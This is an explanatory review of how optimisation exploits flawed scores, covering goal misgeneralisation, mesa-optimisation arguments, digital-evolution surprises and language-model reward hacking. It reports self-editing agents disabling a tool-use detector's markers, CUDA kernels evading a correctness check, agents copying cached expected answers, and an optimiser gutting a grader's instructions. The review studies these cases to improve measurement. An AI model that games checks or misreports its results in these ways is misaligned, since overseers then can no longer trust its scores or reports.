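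The same thing happened with a model that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies performed similarly on the usual test images, but varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cases where a shortcut and the intended skill score equally well from cases where the shortcut scores higher. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which could draw on information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower. A more thorough search makes this kind of problem worse because it is more likely to find a variant that uses the marks. When the shortcut and the skill score equally, a more thorough search doesn't help or hurt, and the outcome depends on chance and on which solution the method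 finds more easily.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

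Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rare cases can determine which rule an agent learns if training includes enough of them. But 2% of a 200-task selection set is only four tasks, and random error could easily hide a difference that small.

An agent with the wrong goal can still get a respectable score. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels reached the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent reached it in 55.50%, and the small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, 59% might look like partial success, as 24.9% on USPTO does to someone who doesn't know the score for always giving the same answer.

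Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for this failure. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not later. They expect agents to learn the proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys became plentiful, the agents still tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed the reward.

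*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning. It describes a scoring function that selects among possible models, where two models can score equally well in training but act differently afterwards. Under the paper's definition, a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting. The small Qwen model on USPTO is probably not an example, because there is little sign that it could classify the reactions at all.

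In one example, researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded "What's 6?" before answering. Every sample dialogue fitted the intended rule of asking for missing values, but also fitted the rule of always asking something first.

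Competence can make the wrong goal more harmful. Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It had learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, although it could see its losses. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost far fewer points.

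None of these experiments used a population-based search, but the ambiguity comes from the score and the training tasks, so any method that selects on the same score starts with the same ambiguity.

### The argument from evolution

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use biological evolution to make a more general argument. They first distinguish what a system was selected to do from what it aims at, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because people designed it to, but it has no aims. A trained model may likewise follow useful rules without pursuing a goal.

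Some models, however, might search through plans and pick those that best meet an internal objective. Training selects such a model for its results, so the internal objective only has to produce good results on the training tasks. If all the doors in a set of training mazes are red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things do equally well. They behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

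Evolution is their real-life example. To a first approximation, it selected organisms for passing on their genes. It produced human brains that make plans, but people mostly plan for things other than spreading their genes, and some choose not to have children. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about food and love, which are easier to pursue than a large number of descendants and used to correlate with it.

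In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. The CoinRun agents now support the modest version of the claim without relying on biology, because their reward was correct and they still learned to do something else.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that the analogy compares the wrong processes. Evolution selects genomes, which shape the brain's structure, how it learns and what it finds rewarding. A person's values then develop through learning during life, and Pope argues that training a neural network resembles this learning more than it resembles evolution. The brain's reward system never rewarded people for spreading their genes as such, so their indifference to it isn't an example of a learner being rewarded for pursuing one goal and acquiring another.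 Pope also points out that modern people learned to like ice cream by eating it in the environment they grew up in, not by moving there from the ancestral one.

Another critic, Jacob Cannell, argues that evolution did rather well by the standard of reproductive fitness, since there are now more than eight billion people. A defender of the analogy can reply that birth rates have fallen far below historical levels in countries where contraception is widely available, as one would expect if people were pursuing something that only used to lead to children. The size of the population so far doesn't show what people will do when they have even more choices.

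How much Pope's objection matters depends on the kind of search. Adding noise to a trained model's weights and keeping the best variants selects their behaviour directly, without evolution's separate levels of selection and learning within a lifetime. Population Based Training is closer to evolution, because each member learns by gradient descent on one measure while the search selects on another. But its winners pass on their trained weights, whereas children don't inherit what their parents have learned. The closest match to evolution would be a search that varied only the training settings or the reward and trained every new model from scratch.

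## What have evolutionary searches exploited in their scoring?

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. He simulated each creature for ten seconds and scored it on its average speed over the ground. Sims hoped for creatures that used limbs or slithered, but the search produced tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted to get a little further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before the ten seconds began.

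*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this story and 31 others from researchers who breed digital organisms, programs and robots. One of the others comes from Peter Krcah, who later tried to breed creatures that jumped. Krcah first measured the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some of the winners were towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. The search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air, raising some scores nearly tenfold.

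GenProg repairs faulty programs by mutating them and favouring the variants that pass the most tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The winning repair always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs that were clearly still broken got perfect scores at the same time. One of them had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare.

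Charles Ofria's case looks the most like deception, though mutation and survival account for all of it without any intention to deceive. Ofria studied digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete for resources, and wanted to stop mutations from speeding up their copying. After every mutation, Ofria's system timed the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves when those inputs appeared. When Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards.

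### Agents that edit their own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model writes the mutations. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming problems.

Each agent consists of a language model and a program around it that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay fixed, and the search changes only the program. One round runs as follows:

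1. The search picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The search scores the new agent on programming problems.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

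Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents gained better editing tools and a routine that attempted a problem several times and had a model choose among the attempts. Two agents in the best agent's lineage scored below their parents, so strict hill climbing would have rejected them.

Much of this improvement is real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages that the search had not used, while the starting agent scored 14.2%. But in a separate search on Polyglot itself, selecting the highest-scoring agent inflated the measured gain. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems used for selection, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes those 50. The gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller.

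### A perfect score from a disabled detector

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues used the same search to fix a fault in the agents. The model sometimes wrote a command and its result without running anything when its input grew very long. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's own account of the project, gives an example in which the model fabricated a record of all the tests passing. Because that record became part of the model's input, the model later treated the tests as passed.

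The new fitness score ranged from 0 to 2, averaged over three programming tasks. On each task, an agent earned up to one point for having no invented tool use in its log, and then up to one more if the model used tools in all its calls. To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agents' code add special markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating the log.

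Over 150 rounds, one variant legitimately reached a score of 1.67, in a line of descent that had tried deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. Its code no longer produced the markers the detector looked for, although the instructions said to leave them alone. Raising a score without delivering the intended quality is called reward hacking, and here it ranked this variant above the legitimate one.

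The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents. They report, without giving figures, that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see that code, which suggests that the model used information about the scorer. The purpose of the change in the published case is less clear. A comment in the altered code describes it as a switch to a more structured record, which is an ordinary programming change. It may have been an attempt to beat the detector or only a tidying of the code, and selection would have rewarded it in either case.

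The project's safeguards included isolated environments, time limits, restricted web access and human supervision. The archive also keeps every change to every agent, and Sakana AI credits this record with exposing the hack. Isolation could not have prevented the hack, because it only protects the host computer from the agents, and the markers were in code the agents were allowed to edit. Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour in their experiments. They suggest exploring designs in which a part of the system that agents cannot modify can evaluate and halt the rest.

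### The speed-ups that Sakana AI withdrew

Three months before the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared, Sakana AI published inflated results from another evolutionary search. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The models received up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and proposed new ones. The search scored kernels on speed, and its evaluation code was supposed to reject any kernel whose output differed from that of PyTorch, a standard software library.

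The report of 20 February 2025 covered 250 tasks. The best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. The median over all 250 was 1.34 times. A few operations appeared to run at least 50 times faster, and the company claimed in its publicity that common operations gained 10 to 100 times.

Outsiders who examined the kernels could not confirm these gains. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user with looking into them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reproduces a correction that the company had issued by 24 February. In it, the company said that the system had sometimes avoided the correctness check by using a memory exploit it found in the evaluation code, and that the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways. The company apologized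 to readers for the oversight, said it had since closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper. It already knew that such exploits were possible, because it had thrown out some early results in which the system reused PyTorch's own answers.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the September revision, reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times for a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. Leaving out the tasks with known loopholes lowered the average to 1.49. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times, and because the score has no upper limit, a few such values can greatly raise the average. If 195 kernels averaged 1.49, for example, five fakes at 67 times would raise the average of all 200 to 3.13. The medians in the February report were less exposed to this problem, but the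 headlines were based on the extreme values.

Many of these loopholes were in the tasks, so fixing the checking code would not have removed them. Some tasks contained operations that a kernel could skip without changing the result, or had outputs that hardly varied between tests. The original benchmark also timed each kernel on inputs of a single size. When the researchers tested their optimised kernels on other input sizes, the kernels for two simple operations lost performance, while the kernel for a more complex operation, from an image-recognition network, kept its advantage.

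Other researchers still screen the kernels that Sakana AI published. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses them for comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, its review starts with the fastest kernel marked as correct. If that kernel games the benchmark, it is rejected and the next fastest is reviewed.

### Answers left in the workspace

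*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems that improve themselves by rewriting instructions. One language model proposes a change to an agent's instructions, the agent works through a set of cases, and the system keeps the change if the score doesn't fall. Another language model often grades the agent's work. Most of the cases involve checking contracts.

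In some early runs, the agents could open files in a workspace that still held results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. Agents found these files and repeated the answers, scoring 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. With the old results and the file tools removed, the same agent instructions scored 68.1%, or 32 cases. On five other sets, scores were also 100% in the exploited runs and between 35.3% and 88.9% in the clean ones.

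An authoring mistake in one of the 47 cases revealed the exploit. The case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, but the agents passed the case.

Wahi calls 68% the agent's true capability, which is a little too definite. The clean run removed the agent's tools as well as the cached answers, and an agent may have legitimate uses for its tools. In one tool-free baseline, four cases timed out because the agent's instructions required opening a reference file it could not reach. Each figure also comes from a single run, although Wahi found that repeating an unchanged set usually changed the result by at most one case. Neither legitimate tool use nor variation between runs could plausibly explain 100% on all six sets.

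Unlike the other exploits, this one did not have to be discovered by a search, because the agents under test read the answers by themselves. It would still have ruined a search. If every variant read the files and scored 100%, selection could not distinguish between them, and if only some did, selection would favour those. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour on SWE-bench Verified. Its agents had internet access so that they could install software, and some used it to look up later versions of the code they were supposed to repair.

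The optimising model in Wahi's systems produced exploits too. In one experiment, it rewrote the instructions of a model that rated qualities of software from 1 to 5, and the search scored each rewrite by the ratings' average distance from reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire marking guide with a placeholder. The rating model then returned text that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program silently recorded a 3 for every quality. Since 3 was close to the typical reference rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search promoted the broken instructions.

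In another case, the optimising model filled the agent's explanations with terms that the grader rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses.

### Bugs and omissions

Some of these exploits depended on a flaw in the measuring code, which here includes the files and records it relies on. Others took advantage of a measure that worked as specified but left out part of what its designers wanted. To tell the two apart, one can ask whether the variant would still have won if the measuring code had worked as intended. The falling towers would have, because they really did move fast, but the program that deleted the answer files would not have won.

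| Case | What allowed the high score | Kind of gap | Source of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling creatures | Falling counted as travel | Incomplete measure | Random mutation |
| Empty list | Tests checked only the order | Incomplete measure | Random mutation |
| Deleted answer files | Missing files earned full marks | Measuring code | Random mutation |
| Organisms that paused | Test inputs differed from normal ones | Incomplete measure | Random mutation |
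| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents could edit the detector's markers | Measuring code | Language model |
| CUDA memory exploit | Some kernels avoided the correctness check | Measuring code | Language model |
| CUDA task loopholes | Tasks rewarded skipped or specialised work | Incomplete measure | Language model |
| Cached answers | Agents could read the expected answers | Measuring code | Language model |
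| Missing marking guide | Unreadable replies received a 3 | Measuring code | Language model |
| Favoured wording | The grader rewarded vocabulary | Incomplete measure | Language model |

It is usually clear how to fix a bug once someone notices it, but an incomplete measure is harder to fix, as Krcah found when the second definition of jumping failed like the first. Adding more terms to the fitness creates another problem. *Reward hacking prevention*, Google Cloud's guide for users of its evolutionary search system AlphaEvolve, warns that a search may raise one part of a combined score without improving the rest, or may incur a penalty because the gain elsewhere is larger. For example, if fitness is a speed score minus 0.1 for each broken rule, a variant that breaks ten rules to gain five points of speed comes out four points ahead.

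The table's last column doesn't correspond to the kind of gap. Random mutation exploited bugs as well as omissions, including when it was applied to modern neural networks. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolution strategy that trained a network to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The network raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million by triggering a bug that the game's original developers hadn't known about. Evolution strategies only add noise to weights and compare scores, so the method couldn't have reasoned about the game's code.

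Language models can reason about how they will be scored, but only some of these cases show them doing so. The clearest case is the cached answers, where one agent's recorded reasoning cites the expected answer and states a plan to output it word for word. Agents also hacked more often when they could see the Darwin Gödel Machine's checking code, which is indirect evidence of such reasoning. The published accounts of the CUDA kernels show what the code did but not why the models wrote it. The missing marking guide required no insight into the scoring, since a careless rewrite would have won just as easily.

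Reasoning matters most for exploits that take several steps. Using the cached answers meant searching the workspace, recognising the right file, finding the current case in it and copying the answer. If a random edit had one chance in 100 of producing each of five steps, it would produce all five about once in ten billion tries. The Darwin Gödel Machine's runs lasted 80 and 150 rounds, and at that scale random edits can find only exploits that are easy to hit by accident. A capable model might put together a long exploit on its first attempt. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways.

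### Why the cases don't give a rate

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose their collection from 90 submissions. They think the most common cause of surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between the intended goal and the fitness function. That is an informed judgement, but nobody counted the searches that ended without a surprise, so the collection can't show how often exploits occur. Many exploits also go unreported, because researchers usually fix the bug and carry on without publishing it.

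Wahi warns against inferring frequencies from the failures in that study, which were found during other work. Its log of 13 automatic rejections in roughly 50 rounds doesn't give a rate for such failures either. Six of the rejected changes simply lowered the score. The log also counts the missing marking guide, although according to the main text it passed the automatic gate and was caught only by a human audit.

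The known exploits are also mostly conspicuous. People tend to look closer at a perfect score, a tenfold jump or a fiftyfold speed-up. They would probably mistake an exploit that made a kernel appear 3% faster for ordinary progress.

Estimating how often searches exploit their scoring requires counting every run and taking a second measurement that the search can't influence. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does both for thousands of runs by three frontier models on GPU kernels and other algorithms, checking the resulting code on tasks withheld from the agents.

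## Does the search method change how badly a proxy is exploited?

Evolution strategies can exploit a faulty score, as one did when it broke a video-game record by triggering a bug. They might still do so less often than reinforcement learning does. Qiu and colleagues reported such a difference in the first version of their paper, from September 2025, and proposed a reason for it.

### A reward for length alone

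Qiu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights to answer concisely. Each question had a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. It depended only on length, so any three characters earned as much as "Red". They trained the model on only two questions and tested it on eight others. Both methods generated 30 answers per question in each of 1,000 updates, and every setting was run four times.

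Some GRPO runs included a KL penalty, which reduces the reward by β times the KL divergence to keep the model close to the original. The table shows settings whose average reward on the test questions passed 0.85, on a rescaled measure that peaks at about 1. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Some runs hacked the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
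| GRPO | no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

With no penalty or a small one, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. ES never did, even without a penalty, and its scores were just as high. The first two rows exclude the hacked runs, so their KL figures are probably too low. The paper doesn't report how many runs were excluded.

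This is a small experiment with one model and one task. If ES hacked the reward in a quarter of all runs, there would still be a one in ten chance of seeing no hacking in the eight ES runs in the table. GRPO also did not hack the reward with a penalty of 0.0167, and its reward of 0.911 was within the noise of the best ES result. GRPO passed 0.85 only at the highest of the four learning rates tried, and that rate often damaged the model when the penalty was small. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the high learning rate Qiu and colleagues had to use to get short answers from GRPO.

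### Does a hack have to survive noise?

Their main explanation is that a hack may be a narrow peak, which scores poorly once ES averages over noisy copies of the model. For small noise and a smooth score, this average is

average score of the copies ≈ the model's own score − ½ × σ² × C

where C is the total downward curvature of the score, summed over all directions. With σ = 0.001, a hack loses 0.1 of its score if C is 200,000. For seven billion weights, that is only about 0.00003 per weight, so the effect could well be large enough to matter. But it applies to every sharp peak, honest or hacked.

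Qiu and colleagues also point to how GRPO explores. It picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it occasionally produces a very unlikely answer. Over 1,000 updates with two questions, it generates 60,000 answers. A nonsense answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about six times by chance, and GRPO would make it more likely each time it scored well. The ES variants always took the most probable token, so a nonsense symbol had to become some variant's most probable token before it could be rewarded. This second explanation doesn't depend on curvature. Running ES with randomly sampled answers would help separate the two explanations.

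Some evidence from gradient-based training supports the curvature explanation. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise posts and measured how sharply its reward fell under 32 random changes to its weights. As each stage of training settled, both this sharpness and the reward model's error on the summaries fell. They then added a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which steers training towards flat regions.

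In one experiment, a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems, and the model in training learned to fool it by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when it was trained without a penalty. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. When an exact checker replaced the judge, the results were much closer, at 72.9% without a penalty, 72.4% with the KL penalty and 75.7% with the gradient penalty.

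If flatness is what protects a model, gradient-based training can have the same protection as ES. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a proxy may have peaks that are flat but wrong, although they saw none. The chemistry test described earlier probably has one, because random noise so easily leads to the constant answer. Evolutionary searches that edit programs lack the protection of flatness because they don't average over noisy weights. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied mathematicians working with one such search, AlphaEvolve, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. In one case, the search redefined what the length of a list meant.

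Hoy and colleagues found that the low KL divergence under ES isn't general either. As a fraction of the divergence on the trained task, the divergence on other tasks averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO. With three runs each and a standard deviation of 0.41 for ES, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an ES advantage.

### Picking the best of many answers

A builder can also optimise a score without changing the model. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the builder keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence between this procedure and the original model has a simple formula.

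Rank every answer the model might give by its score, and let u be the fraction of the model's answers that score lower. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. For the best of n, the other n − 1 answers must all score lower, so selection makes an answer at u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers:

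KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.19 for two answers, 1.8 for 16, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. If answers can tie, the formula gives an upper limit.

The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n, so selection can make no answer more than n times as likely as it was before. If the model gives a hacked answer once in a million attempts, the best of 10,000 will be a hacked answer at most 1% of the time. A single round of random variants has the same limit, so the winner of 5,000 variants is at most 5,000 times as likely to be a hacked model as a variant chosen at random. Repeated rounds remove the limit because each starts from the previous winner, which may already be partway to a hack. Reinforcement learning has no such limit either, because it also builds on its earlier updates.

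### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far a learned reward can be optimised before quality suffers. A reward model with six billion weights stood in for human judges, and its score was the "gold" standard. The proxies were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, trained to predict its choices on 90,000 comparisons, with another 10,000 kept for testing. The team then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

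Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score followed

best-of-n: gold = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Both gold-score curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at a KL divergence of 4, or about 148 answers, and the gold score would return to its starting value at about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up under more optimization.

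Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to exploit the proxy as badly. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. Some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-targeted change can affect both scores greatly.

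When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score. This is the most direct evidence that the damage depends more on how far the search raises the proxy score than on how it does so. However, the experiment did not include an evolution strategy. Its gold standard was also another reward model of the same design as the proxies, so it could not reveal errors that the gold model shared with them.

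Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall but made the formulas less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect.

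Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with the judge, the penalty kept training from ruining the model. Early stopping might have prevented this too, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

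Developers now rely more on rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct final answer, because these allow much longer training. Models trained on learned preferences still exploit the proxy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Habits that earned high scores spread to most responses and even into the models' reasoning, which the reward model did not score.

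### Weights, selection and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to exploit a proxy: changing a model's weights, selecting among its answers and rewriting its prompt. Its numbers come from an exact calculation for an imaginary model with only five possible outputs, not from running language models.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
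|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B overrates the most common one, a. The average true reward starts at 0.3085.

A simple calculation represents each search method. For weights, it multiplies each output's probability by exp(λ × proxy score), with λ rising from 0 to 20, so it can move probability freely between outputs. For selection, it uses best-of-n, which picks the answer with the highest proxy score from up to 4,096 answers. For prompts, it adjusts a single parameter within a limited range, which shifts probability in a fixed pattern, towards output e in one direction and output a in the other.

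The next table shows the average true reward under Proxy A. Wahi reports the final values and the peaks for weights and selection, and the other entries follow from the same formulas.

| Stand-in | Peak | At the end | When the proxy score is 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Prompts | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With selection, the true reward peaks at eight answers and is below its starting value at 100. When the methods are compared at an equal proxy score of 0.79, selection looks safest and prompts look worst. The order is reversed at the end of the search, where prompts look safest only because the limit on the dial stops the prompt search early.

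A search that can't go far from the original model is still at risk if the proxy's error is in outputs that model often gives, as with Proxy B. The model gives the wrongly scored output half the time, so picking whichever of just two answers the proxy scores higher lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. The prompt stand-in ends with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy score of 0.87.

Wahi makes the same point about KL divergence with a three-output example. One model is much further from the original than another (0.280 against 0.013), but it has moved away from the overrated output, so the proxy overstates its quality less. KL divergence can still limit how much the proxy's average error changes. If the error varies over a range of M, the average error for a model at a given KL divergence can differ from the original model's by at most M × √(KL/2). With M = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, that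 is 0.1. Limiting the length of a prompt gives no such guarantee, because one added line can change a model's behaviour completely.

The stand-ins are much simpler than the methods they represent. Real training doesn't move probability freely between five outputs, and real prompts don't work by adjusting a single number. The calculation shows that no ranking of the methods holds for every proxy, but it can't show how often each method goes wrong in practice.

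*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search, using the same reward for both, in a task where a language model looked for loopholes in simulated institutions. The evolutionary search kept a population of written strategies, which a language model combined and mutated. According to Wahi, reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes, and a widely quoted 25-fold gap comes from only one of the examples, about social media. The evolutionary search changed text, not weights, so the result is weak evidence about evolution strategies that add noise to weights. It may also have done worse only because it was a weaker search.

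### Does gradient descent favour solutions that generalise?

The search method might also affect how well a network generalizes. A large network can fit its training examples in many ways, including some that fail on every new example. Gradient descent usually finds a fit that works on new examples, and many researchers have credited this to gradient descent itself. If they were right, a search without gradients would lose this benefit.

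Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested the idea by training networks without gradients. Their simplest method, guess-and-check, redrew every weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network classified all the training images correctly. The task was to tell apart two classes of handwritten digits or photographs. The network had more than 10,000 weights and only 2 to 32 training images, and was flexible enough to fit those images perfectly while getting all 10,000 test images wrong.

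The guessed networks classified new images about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues' explanation is that, among the weight settings that fit the training images, those that generalise take up far more space than those that don't, so a random draw usually lands on one that generalises.

Chiang and colleagues stress in a talk on the work that the match holds only between networks with the same training loss. Two networks can both classify every training image correctly and still differ in how clearly they separate the classes, and networks with lower loss did better on new images. Guess-and-check mostly finds networks with higher loss, so gradient descent is much better in a comparison that ignores loss.

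The training sets had to be tiny because random guessing quickly becomes impractical as images are added. If a random network had an even chance of classifying each image correctly, it would fit ten images about once in 1,000 tries and 32 images about once in four billion. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that improve a network by trial and error, such as changing one weight at a time. The networks they found also generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. But these searches don't draw at random from all the networks that fit, so they don't test the volume explanation directly.

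*Deep lifts* supports the volume explanation with a proof. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D, drawn at random from all those that fit n training examples. Suppose a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could also explain the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new example is then at most about

w × d × W × D ÷ n

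The small network fits inside the large one in very many ways, because many of the spare weights can vary without changing the result. These copies take up much more of the weight space than the networks that fit the examples but generalise badly. For a network 1,000 units wide and ten layers deep, containing a small network ten wide and three deep, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. Madhow and Wang also cite Mingard and colleagues (2021), who treat gradient descent itself as a kind of Bayesian sampling, in which the chance of ending at a solution depends on how much of the weight space leads to it.

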